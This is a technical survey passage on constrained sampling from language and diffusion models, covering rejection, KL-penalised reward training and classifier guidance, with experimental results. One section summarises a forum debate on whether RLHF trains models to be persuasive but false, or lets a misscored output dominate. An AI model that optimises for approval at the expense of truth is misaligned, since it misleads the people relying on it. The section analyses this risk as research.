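Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate g and then draws whole outputs from it until one passes. Rejection guarantees that the final output meets the constraint, and training reduces the number of draws needed.

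Let s be the distribution of the trained model, Zₛ its acceptance rate and s′ the distribution of the outputs that pass. On valid outputs, s(y) equals Zₛ · s′(y). Putting this into the formula for the KL divergence gives

KL(g‖s) = KL(g‖s′) + log(1/Zₛ).

The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after rejection, and the second measures how much redrawing is needed. Neither can be negative, so training that brings s closer to g limits both.

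In the earlier four-reply example, where a rule forbids A, g gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. Suppose a trained model gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05, and gives A the remaining 0.05. Then 95 per cent of its outputs pass, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. But after rejection, the probability of B is only 0.53 and that of C is 0.42. Of the total divergence of 0.227 bits, 0.153 bits come from distortion and 0.074 bits from the rejected draws.

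Rejection can't correct this distortion, because the outputs it accepts keep the same relative odds they had in the model it draws from. Kim and colleagues also tried using the trained model as a proposal for MCMC, which converges to g, but it converged very slowly, and each step took at least as much computation as a full run of GUARD.

The researchers compared several ways to obtain s. The simplest is to ask for the constraint in the prompt. Another is to sample from the original model, keep the valid outputs and train on them, but this yields few examples when the acceptance rate is low. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) instead samples from the model as it learns. It weights each valid output by g(y)/s(y), which gives more weight to outputs the model still produces too rarely. As the model improves, more of its samples are valid. DPG learns slowly at first because few samples are valid,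 so the researchers began by training on valid outputs from a prompted model.

In their main experiment, Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, had to write 30 tokens containing the string "amazing". Without a prompt, it did so about once in 435 draws. After training with 800,000 draws, 41.6 per cent of outputs passed, or about one in 2.4. If a draw takes as much compute in training as in use, and we ignore the compute needed to update the weights, training saves compute overall after about 1,850 passing outputs.

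The divergence KL(g‖s′) was 0.633, using natural logarithms. The researchers compared this with a program that lets the original model write freely and forces "amazing" in as the last token if it hasn't appeared yet, much as a mask with a 30-token limit would. The divergence of g from that program was 6.06. This is almost exactly log(1/Z) for the original model, because the program produces the word naturally no more often than the model did.

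In a second experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to continue a gloomy two-sentence opening and end the story happily. A story passed if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.5 to 30.6 per cent.

Prompting also raised acceptance in both experiments, but it made the outputs more alike. The table shows how much the valid outputs overlapped in sequences of four words (a measure called Self-BLEU) and how similar they were in meaning. Lower numbers indicate more variety:

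| Source of the valid outputs | "Amazing": word overlap | "Amazing": similarity in meaning | Stories: word overlap | Stories: similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, redrawn until valid (g) | 0.057 | 0.365 | 0.458 | 0.876 |
| DPG training, then rejection | 0.067 | 0.372 | 0.469 | 0.868 |
| Prompt, then rejection | 0.193 | 0.488 | 0.621 | 0.956 |

Under g, "amazing" could appear almost anywhere in the text. The prompted model usually put it near the beginning and wrote generic text around it. Its stories also turned cheerful abruptly and early. The trained models showed little of either tendency. Kim and colleagues note that the "amazing" test is especially difficult for prompting, because the original model started with no text and could write about any subject.

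### What a prompt conditions on

A prompt can condition a model exactly, but only on how a text begins. If a developer wants texts that begin with "Once upon a time", they can give the model those words and let it continue. The outputs then follow the model's conditional distribution for that opening, and each takes only one draw.

Most constraints don't specify how the text begins. One of Kim and colleagues' prompts was "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'." This conditions the model on text that begins with that instruction, which isn't the same as conditioning on text that contains the word. A writer who has just read the instruction might well use the word immediately and have little else to say, which may be why the prompted outputs were so uniform.

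Training can aim at conditions that no fixed set of words expresses, such as text that readers will rate as positive, text without violence, or a record of a legal chess game. The condition has to be easy to check and common enough that the model sometimes meets it during training. For example, neither prompting nor training can make a model begin its text with the factors of a very large number if nobody knows them, because the developer can't put them in the prompt and the model won't find them by chance. When the condition is merely uncommon, a prompt can produce the early successes that training needs, as it did for GUARD.

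Training on one set of prompts also changes how the model responds to others, and the reward doesn't determine how. A model rewarded for cheerful text might learn to describe a world where people are kinder, or one where the law forbids gloomy writing. Both kinds of text could earn the same reward in training but differ greatly on other prompts. Whole-output rejection avoids this problem because it applies the same test to every prompt's outputs and doesn't change the weights.

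### Drafting before the mask applies

A prompt can also make token masking less disruptive. In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, Reddy and colleagues let the model write a draft without the mask, then add the draft to the prompt and apply the mask to a second reply. The draft usually makes the required format more probable, so the valid mass is higher at each step. In the equation example from an earlier section, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return JSON with only the final answer. With the mask alone, the wrong answer, 27, had a probability of 0.46. With the draft in the prompt, the correct answer, 14, had a probability close to 1.

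Drafting raised the average share of correct, valid answers from 32.9 to 43.5 per cent across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, a 1B model improved from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent and a 14B model from 86.4 to 95.2 per cent.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the earlier losses came from the mask or from asking for JSON. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems:

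| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asks for JSON, no mask | Prompt asks for JSON, mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute this second loss to rescaling at steps where valid tokens have little probability. But if the format has room only for an answer, as in the equation example, the mask also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. A draft fixes both problems, so its success doesn't show which one mattered more.

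The draft also changes the prompt, and therefore p and g. The final answers are closer to what the model would conclude after working through the problem, but not necessarily closer to the conditional distribution for the original prompt. A developer who wants correct answers will usually prefer this, but one who wants to know how often the model would give each valid answer without a draft would get a misleading result.

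Drafting recovered most of the accuracy lost to the mask for four of the models. The 7B and 14B models still scored 18 and 12 points below their unmasked versions. On GSM-Symbolic, another test set, the two smallest models only matched unmasked prompting with worked examples. On FOLIO, where models had to translate statements into formal logic, no more than 1 per cent of answers were both correct and valid with prompting alone. Masking raised this to 15 to 23 per cent, and drafting first raised it further, to 18 to 32 per cent.

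Because the second reply mostly restates the draft, a smaller model can write it. When a 7B model wrote the draft and a 1.5B model wrote the second reply, about 91 per cent of the answers on GSM8K were correct, more than the 14B model got right under a mask alone. The program can also generate several drafts and use the answer that most of them reach. Averaged over all six models, voting among 13 drafts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78 to 83 per cent, while voting among 13 answers written under a mask raised accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent.

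### Training with a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. A program gives each output a score, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If valid outputs get 1 and invalid ones get 0, the average reward equals the acceptance rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the training signal then depends only on whether an output is correct, not on how the model spreads its probability among correct outputs. In the five-bit example, g and a model that always writes 00000 both get an average reward of 1.

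Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(s‖p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this achieves. Let r(y) be the reward for an output, and define a reweighted version of the original model:

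p_β(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β,

where Z_β makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to maximize then equals β · [log Z_β − KL(s‖p_β)]. Since Z_β doesn't depend on s, the best possible result is s = p_β. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

With a yes-or-no reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. Valid outputs therefore keep their relative odds at any β, and a smaller β only makes invalid outputs rarer. If 1 per cent of the original model's outputs are valid, the ideal trained model produces valid outputs 2.7 per cent of the time at β = 1, 60 per cent at β = 0.2 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.1.

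As β approaches zero, p_β approaches g, so conditioning is the limit of this kind of training. A developer wouldn't need to reach that limit, because rejecting the ideal model's remaining invalid outputs gives exactly g at any β. In theory, then, training and filtering can have the same target. Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of target from the method of approximating it, since either can go wrong.

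### Why rewarded models lose variety

Real training often misses this target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reviews growing evidence that models trained on yes-or-no rewards become more likely to solve a problem on one try but less likely to solve it in many tries, sometimes falling below the original model. Conditioning on correctness could never cause such a fall, because it removes every wrong answer, so the fall shows that training has moved away from g.

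One cause is that some developers drop the penalty, so nothing preserves the relative odds of the correct answers. Dymetman argues that a weak penalty can also fail. A real model can't represent every distribution, so training can only produce one that the model can represent. When β is small, training favors raising the share of valid outputs over staying close to the original model.

He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The first candidate is valid 93 per cent of the time and keeps the original odds among the valid outputs. The second is valid 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. With the probabilities he gives, training would favor the second candidate whenever β is below about 0.064. Filtering out the first candidate's invalid 7 per cent would produce exactly g, taking an average of 1.08 draws per output. No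 filter could restore the variety missing from the second.

Reward training with a penalty minimizes KL(s‖p_β), which can stay small even when the model rarely produces some of the valid outputs. Developers can't replace p_β with g in that formula, because KL(s‖g) is infinite for any model that can still produce an invalid output. GUARD minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(g‖s), which is usually finite. It grows large when the model gives valid outputs too little probability, and it penalizes probability on invalid outputs less.

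Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, built a training method with a setting, α, that moves between the two directions. They tested it on writing proofs in Lean, where a program can check every proof. Models trained with α near one did better on the first try, while those trained with a low α were more likely to find at least one proof in 256 tries and solved more problems on that measure than any earlier method in the comparison. A model trained with a low α makes more invalid attempts, but a reliable checker can reject them, so such a model suits a system that filters its outputs.

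### Whether training breaks correlations that filtering keeps

A different objection applies when the test is only a proxy for what people want. It arose in a debate under Buck's (2022) post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward usually comes from a model trained to predict people's preferences. Buck wrote that RLHF doesn't seem worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful.

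A commenter called davidad replied that people sometimes approve of impressive but false answers. He argued that ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other facts, and that a model trained on ordinary text preserves some of this connection. Filtering for answers that sound good therefore also tends to select answers that are good. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and may train it to sound good in ways that break the connection.

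Erik Jenner gave a simple version of the argument. Suppose each output has a measurable score and a true quality. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs gives an average score of about 3.2 and an average quality of about 1.6. Training could instead raise the average score to 3.2 without changing the average quality, which would stay at 0.

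Buck had answered davidad that a KL penalty leads to the original distribution with higher weights on the outputs people like, so there is no general reason to expect worse results than from choosing the best of several outputs. Calculating the penalty in Jenner's example supports this. Raising X alone moves the model by a KL divergence of about 6.8, while also raising Y to 1.6, as the correlation implies, moves it by only about 5.1. Both changes receive the same reward, so ideal training with a KL penalty favors the one that preserves the correlation.

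The dispute therefore turns on how close real training comes to the ideal. Sam Marks described a model that mixes three components. One makes outputs both true and persuasive, one makes them only true, and one makes them only persuasive. Training can change the share of each component but not the components themselves. Suppose the shares start out equal and each component's strength varies with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are 1 for the first two components and 2 for the one that is only persuasive:

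| | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, average | 1 | 0.67 |
| Outputs selected for a persuasiveness of 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Model trained for persuasiveness | 2 | 0 |

Training changes only the component that affects persuasiveness but not truth, because changing it raises the reward fastest. Selection also improves truth, though only about one output in 59 is persuasive enough to be selected.

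Paul Christiano replied that this model can't represent the distribution that selection produces, and that with a KL penalty, only such a limit can cause this kind of mismatch. Marks had made a similar point, and he doubted that his example explained the failures researchers had seen in RLHF, since choosing the best of many outputs can fail too. Davidad said the penalty made him feel only slightly better about RLHF. He expected training to concentrate on a few outputs before the penalty could restore the rest. Dymetman's later analysis somewhat supports that worry, but it concerns variety among correct answers and doesn't test whether training separates persuasiveness from truth.

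The form of the reward also matters. A commenter, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one bad sentence that mistakenly gets a reward of 100,000. If a filter accepts any sentence with a reward above 99, the bad sentence makes up about one in 10,000 of the accepted outputs. Under the formula for p_β, the same sentence makes up more than half of all outputs unless β is above roughly 7,200. With a penalty that strong, the best ordinary sentence would be only about 1.4 per cent more likely than the worst, so training would achieve almost nothing. A yes-or-no reward avoids this problem because the bad sentence gets the same reward as every other sentence that passes.

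Buck also cited an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues that compared reinforcement learning with choosing the best of n outputs. For both methods, the score used for selection was similarly related to a separate score that stood in for true quality. LawrenceC added that the trained model had moved much further from the original at the same selection score. Davidad objected that even the second score might reflect quick human approval, while he was concerned with what people would conclude after careful research. Rohin Shah thought filtering could be riskier in one respect, because it can reach a very high score only by picking ever more extreme outputs, while training can change how the model generates outputs.

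## Rejection and guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators and motion planners use, refine the whole output at once over many small steps instead of generating it from left to right.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real examples, in amounts ranging from barely noticeable to overwhelming, and a network learns to estimate the clean example from the noisy one. To generate an output, a program starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean output, and the program moves the noisy state slightly toward that estimate, often adding a little fresh noise. The image or path is finished when the noise level reaches zero.

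The network's estimate is an average of all the clean outputs that could lie behind the noisy state, weighted by their probability. The average also determines the score, which is the gradient of the log probability and points in the direction in which the noisy state becomes more probable fastest. For noise with standard deviation σ,

score = (average clean output − noisy state) / σ².

### Why a half-finished sample is hard to check

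Suppose a robot's planner passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Early in a run, the average of these paths goes straight through the pillar, so a collision check on the average fails even though every finished path would pass. The check can also pass when every finished path would fail, because the average of paths that hit walls on both sides may run safely down the middle.

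Checking the noisy state itself is no better, because the noise randomly scatters the points of the path. A program can stop left-to-right text generation as soon as the prefix makes a violation certain. But later steps in a diffusion model can remove almost any violation, so failure is seldom certain until the run is nearly over.

### Rejecting and projecting

Suppose a model places a car anywhere from 0 to 10 meters from the left edge of a road, with equal probability, but the road is only 8 meters wide. Rejecting finished samples that put the car off the road, and drawing again, spreads the cars evenly over the 8 meters. This even spread is the conditional distribution g, by the same proof as for text. The method takes 1.25 full runs per car on average.

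Projection moves an invalid state to the nearest valid one. If a program projects only finished samples, the 20 per cent of cars that were off the road all end up exactly at the road's right edge, where g puts almost none. If the program projects at every step, later steps can move a car away from the edge again. Every output is valid as long as the last operation is a projection, but this doesn't guarantee that the positions follow g.

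Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, compared a projected diffusion model with six other methods on artificial data. The valid points filled a ball, and the data formed clusters centered on its surface. Each method's score was the distance its samples would have to move to match the target distribution. In 20 dimensions, all of the projected model's samples were valid, but its score of 0.0257 was the worst of the seven. An unconstrained model scored 0.0087, and 90.9 per cent of its samples were valid, so redrawing the invalid ones would have taken only 1.1 runs per valid sample. In 8 dimensions, the projected model did almost as well as the unconstrained one. The models were also trained differently, so projection may not explain the whole gap.

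Projection also requires finding the nearest valid state, which is easy when the valid states form a ball but hard when a dozen cars must not overlap.

### What exact guidance requires

Guidance adds a push toward valid outputs at every step. The right push depends on h, the probability that a run continuing from the current noisy state x ends in a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the states that occur in successful runs have the density p(x) · h(x) / Z. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z, because it is the same for every x:

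score for valid outputs = score + gradient of log h(x).

This is the future-validity rule for tokens in continuous form. If h is the same in every direction, there is no push.

Developers usually estimate h with a classifier, so they call the method classifier guidance. *Don't be so Negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method samples exactly from g if the classifier gives the correct probability at every noise level. The classifier has to learn from the model's own samples, because the original training data contains only valid examples and can't be used to measure how often the model fails.

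Even a well-trained classifier can be wrong if its training set has the wrong proportions. Invalid samples may be rare, so it is natural to train on equal numbers of valid and invalid ones. If a fraction α of the model's samples are valid, such a classifier reports the odds

balanced odds = true odds · (1 − α)/α.

In the road example, α is 0.8. If a run has a 90 per cent chance of ending on the road, the true odds are 9 to 1, but the balanced classifier gives 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. The gradient of log h is (1 − h) times the gradient of the log odds, and balancing changes only the factor (1 − h). That factor is 0.31 instead of 0.10, so the push is about three times too strong and too few cars end up near the edge. Naderiparizi and colleagues saw this effect on a checkerboard of points, where a balanced classifier pushed samples inward from the boundaries of the squares. Their correction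 weights valid examples by α in training and invalid ones by 1 − α.

### Why common guidance misses its target

Many developers avoid training a special classifier by applying an ordinary check to the network's estimate of the clean output and following the check's gradient. This can fail, as in the pillar example. Just before the path commits to left or right, h is 1 in every direction, so the correct push is zero. But the network's estimate at that point is a path through the pillar, so the check's gradient gives a strong push.

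Another common change is to multiply the push by a weight w. Over a small step, this is equivalent to replacing h with h to the power w. When w is not 1, this changes the choices made while h is still between 0 and 1, so the finished samples may not follow g. This can happen even though h is either 0 or 1 at the end of a run, when raising it to a power has no effect.

A process with one intermediate choice shows the distortion. Suppose a model reaches state A or B with equal probability, and runs end validly 90 per cent of the time from A and 50 per cent of the time from B. Under g, 64 per cent of valid outputs come from A. If w is 2, the program chooses A with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or 76 per cent. If w is 5, the probability is 95 per cent. A larger weight makes runs more likely to end validly but reduces variety, and rejecting the remaining invalid outputs does not restore the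 missing outputs from B.

A push can also leave a sample with more or less noise than the network expects at that step. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jung and colleagues (2024) and Youngrok Park and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss of quality under guidance to this mismatch. Both groups trained another network to estimate the actual noise level so that the program could correct for it.

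### Collision-free traffic

In work first released in 2023, Naderiparizi and colleagues wanted an alternative to rejection for self-driving cars. A car's planner can't keep redrawing paths while the car is moving, so it has to generate enough in parallel that at least one is almost certain to be valid. If each path is invalid with probability ε and the planner may fail with probability δ, it needs log δ / log ε paths. For example, if half of the paths are invalid and the planner may fail one time in a billion, it needs 30 paths.

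In the main test, which was simpler, a diffusion model placed 12 vehicles on a road map, and a program called the oracle checked whether any vehicles overlapped or left the road. The team sampled scenes from the model, labeled them with the oracle, and trained a classifier on noisy versions of them. They then repeated the process on the guided model, adding a second classifier to correct what the first had missed. Finally, they trained a single network to reproduce the guided model's steps, so the classifiers no longer had to run.

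The last column of the table is a measure of how probable the model makes real scenes that it didn't see in training:

| Method | Scenes with a violation | Fit to real scenes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.3% | −27.5 |
| Ordinary classifier, applied to the estimated clean scene | 21.4% | −244 |
| Noise-aware classifier, balanced without correction | 15.2% | −28.0 |
| Noise-aware classifier, corrected | 17.2% | −27.7 |
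| Two corrected classifiers | 12.2% | −28.0 |
| Two corrected classifiers, merged into one network | 5.6% | −27.0 |

The ordinary classifier worsened the fit by far the most and removed only about a quarter of the violations. The correction for balancing made much less difference. With 71 per cent of scenes valid, the uncorrected push is at most 2.4 times too strong. The correction would matter more for a model that rarely breaks the rule.

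None of these models matched g. A perfect classifier would eliminate violations and make every valid scene 1.41 times as probable, which would improve the fit. Instead, the fit got slightly worse until the team merged the networks. They attribute this to approximations in training and imperfect classifiers.

Rejection is also less wasteful here than in the planning example. The unguided model needs 1.41 runs per valid scene on average, and the valid scenes follow g exactly. The best guided model needs 1.06. Guidance therefore reduces the number of runs by a quarter for a developer who builds a collection of scenes overnight, but it introduces some distortion. If a system must have a valid scene immediately, with the same tolerance of one failure in a billion, guidance reduces the number of parallel runs from 17 to 8.

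The method helped less with human motion. The share of generated movements in which the body sank into the ground fell from 27.7 to 24.3 per cent after one round, and the movements became slightly more realistic.

### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Liang and colleagues, from the same research group, instead train the model to use the constraint's gradient, in a method they call MBM++. They start from a finished model, freeze its weights, and add a small network, which they train on real data with the ordinary training objective. The constraint has to be a smooth penalty that is zero for valid outputs. At each step, the program estimates the clean output and computes the penalty's gradient there. The small network turns this gradient into an extra input for the frozen model, and the program also subtracts the gradient from the model's output.

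The ordinary objective is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the real data, so a perfect small network would correct the original model's other errors as well as its violations. Sampling from g would keep those other errors, so the ideal result of this training differs from g. In practice, the small network can correct only some of the errors and violations, so the fine-tuned model may still produce invalid outputs.

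The team tested the method on ten balls bouncing in a box, with a model that had learned from 100,000 simulations. They compared it with MPGD, a 2024 guidance method that uses the gradient at the estimated clean output without any training, and with MBM, their own earlier fine-tuning method:

| Method | Balls overlapping | Balls crossing the wall | Fit to the simulations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
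| Original model | 38.12% | 6.29% | −21.7 |
| MPGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | −27.1 |
| MBM | 2.86% | 1.91% | −22.2 |
| MBM++ | 0.01% | 0.03% | −22.8 |

MPGD removed every violation but fitted the simulations much worse. MBM++ came close to zero violations, and its fit worsened by a fifth as much. The comparison may be unfair to MPGD because the team left out the step that MPGD uses to keep samples realistic.

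The gap was narrower on recorded traffic, where a model predicts three seconds of driving from one second of observation. MPGD cut the off-road rate from 8.12 to 0.29 per cent, and MBM++ cut it to 0.44 per cent. MBM++ had fewer collisions, and the best of its six predictions was closer to what the drivers did (an average error of 0.180, compared with 0.195 for MPGD and 0.194 for the original model). In one scene, MPGD made a car accelerate abruptly during a right turn, which nearly caused a collision.

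Liang and colleagues write that their method avoids the loss of diversity seen with guidance. But the spread of final positions fell from 2.483 in the original model to 2.352 with their method, slightly below MPGD's 2.372. Removing off-road endings should reduce the spread somewhat, but we can't tell from these numbers whether valid endings were lost too.

Many constraints have no smooth penalty, only a program that accepts or rejects outputs. For this case, Huan and colleagues use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns a velocity that carries noise to a finished output. After ordinary training, a second network learns to predict from intermediate states whether the output will pass. Further training adjusts the first network using the second network's gradient, with a penalty that grows while the pass rate is below a target and shrinks when it is above.

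They prove that the ideal result gives valid outputs a total probability of b and invalid ones 1 − b, and keeps the training data's relative probabilities within each group. Rejecting the invalid outputs would therefore give the training distribution restricted to valid outputs, and would take an average of 1/b runs per valid output.

In one of their tests, they trained models on patches of a chaotic system that obeys a known equation, and used a solver to check each generated patch. All of the training patches passed, but only 14.2 per cent of the ordinary model's outputs did. Further training with the solver's results raised this to 97.7 per cent, which would reduce the average number of runs per valid patch from seven to about one. A second test, with a looser tolerance, showed that filtering the training data is a poor substitute for filtering the outputs. Only 39.5 per cent of the training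 patches passed, and discarding the rest before training raised the model's pass rate from 9.8 to 33.2 per cent, while the new method reached 90.5.

### Engineering designs

Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, tested several kinds of model on two artificial problems and 12 engineering tasks, such as designing bicycle frames and ship hulls. In one artificial problem, the data formed several clusters with a forbidden zone in the middle of each. In the other, it filled a square with many circular holes. Similarity to the true distribution runs from 0 to 1:

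| | Clusters: invalid | Clusters: similarity | Square: invalid | Square: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 8.60% | 0.820 | 14.97% | 0.848 |
| With classifier guidance | 0.26% | 0.404 | 5.92% | 0.821 |

On the clusters, guidance removed nearly all invalid samples but halved the similarity. The guided samples were more spread out than the unguided ones, so the classifier probably pushed them past the ring of valid points around each forbidden zone.

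Regenwetter and colleagues note that a trained classifier can instead reject finished designs. The figures in the table suggest that this would be hard to beat. With an exact check, redrawing would remove every invalid sample from the cluster problem and take an average of 1.09 runs per accepted sample. If the classifier missed 5 per cent of invalid samples and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of valid ones, redrawing would take 1.15 runs, and 0.5 per cent of the accepted samples would be invalid. Valid samples would keep the same odds relative to one another except where the classifier makes mistakes, most likely near the edges of the forbidden zones.

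Rejection takes many draws for the ship hulls. An ordinary model trained on 30,000 valid hulls produced a valid one only 6 per cent of the time, so each valid hull would take about 17 draws. The researchers' method, which also trains on invalid examples, raised the rate to 8 per cent, or about 13 draws.

Training on invalid examples helped more on other tasks, but could make the generated designs less similar to real ones. Most of the tests used GANs, which train a generator to produce examples that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. An earlier version of the method also trains the second network to classify invalid designs as fake. This version produced the lowest rate of invalid designs on eight of the 12 tasks. Its designs resembled real ones less closely than an ordinary GAN's did on nine of the 12, though only four of these differences were statistically significant.

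### Diffusion models that write text

A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks. At each step it predicts a probability for every token at every position, and the program fills in some positions and leaves the others blank for later steps. The predictions for different positions are independent, so a token mask at each position isn't enough to guarantee valid output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a mask has to allow a decimal point in either position, but independent draws can then produce "..".

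The method handles any constraint that a finite automaton can check by reading the text from left to right. Because the model predicts tokens independently within a step, the chance of a valid ending depends only on the position and the automaton's state. A program can therefore compute these chances exactly, working backward from the end, and then draw tokens with the future-validity rule.

Suppose the model gives "1" and "." a probability of 0.5 each in both positions. After a "1", either character makes a valid number, so the chance of a valid ending is 1. After a ".", only "1" does, so the chance is 0.5. The program therefore starts with "1" two thirds of the time, and "11", "1." and ".1" each come out with probability 1/3. This is exactly the conditional distribution for that step's predictions.

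Conditioning a diffusion model's prediction exactly at each step doesn't guarantee that the finished text follows the correct conditional distribution. Suppose a model writes "heavy rain" and "strong coffee" 45 per cent of the time each, and "strong rain" and "heavy coffee" 5 per cent each. If the second word must be "rain", the first should be "heavy" 90 per cent of the time. But while both words are still blank, the model gives each candidate word a probability of 50 per cent and treats the two positions as independent. Requiring "rain" therefore leaves "heavy" and "strong" equally likely. If the program fills in the first word at this step, it writes "strong rain" 50 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

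The error disappears here if the program fills in "rain" first, because the model then predicts the first word given "rain". Diffusion language models usually start with the positions they are most confident about. Dang and Ermon compute this confidence after applying the constraint, which makes "rain" certain and puts it first. On one set of function calls in Python format, this raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, an openly available model, to 69.7 per cent, from 61.5 per cent with the model's original confidence. It made little difference with JSON, and accuracy fell slightly on one set.

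The largest gains came when the program sampled tokens at random instead of taking the most probable ones. On real user requests for function calls in JSON, Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 22.3 to 69.0 per cent. Only 31.2 per cent of its unconstrained outputs had the right format, and about 71 per cent of those were correct. Redrawing invalid outputs might therefore have done about as well with three or four runs per request, though this estimate gives too much weight to easy requests, whose outputs are valid more often. In Python format only 4.4 per cent were valid, so redrawing would take far more runs. The automaton added 4 per cent to the running time, because the program splits the text into halves and processes them in parallel.

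The constraint helped little on tasks where format wasn't the main difficulty. When the program took the most probable tokens, Dream-7B's accuracy on symbolic mathematics problems rose only from 39.9 to 40.2 per cent.

For database queries, even the single-step guarantee fails. An automaton with exactly one path for each query would be too large, so Dang and Ermon used one that can accept the same query by several paths. The method weights each query by its number of paths, so a query with two paths is twice as likely as it should be relative to a query with one. Like other methods based on finite automata, it can't handle general context-free grammars.
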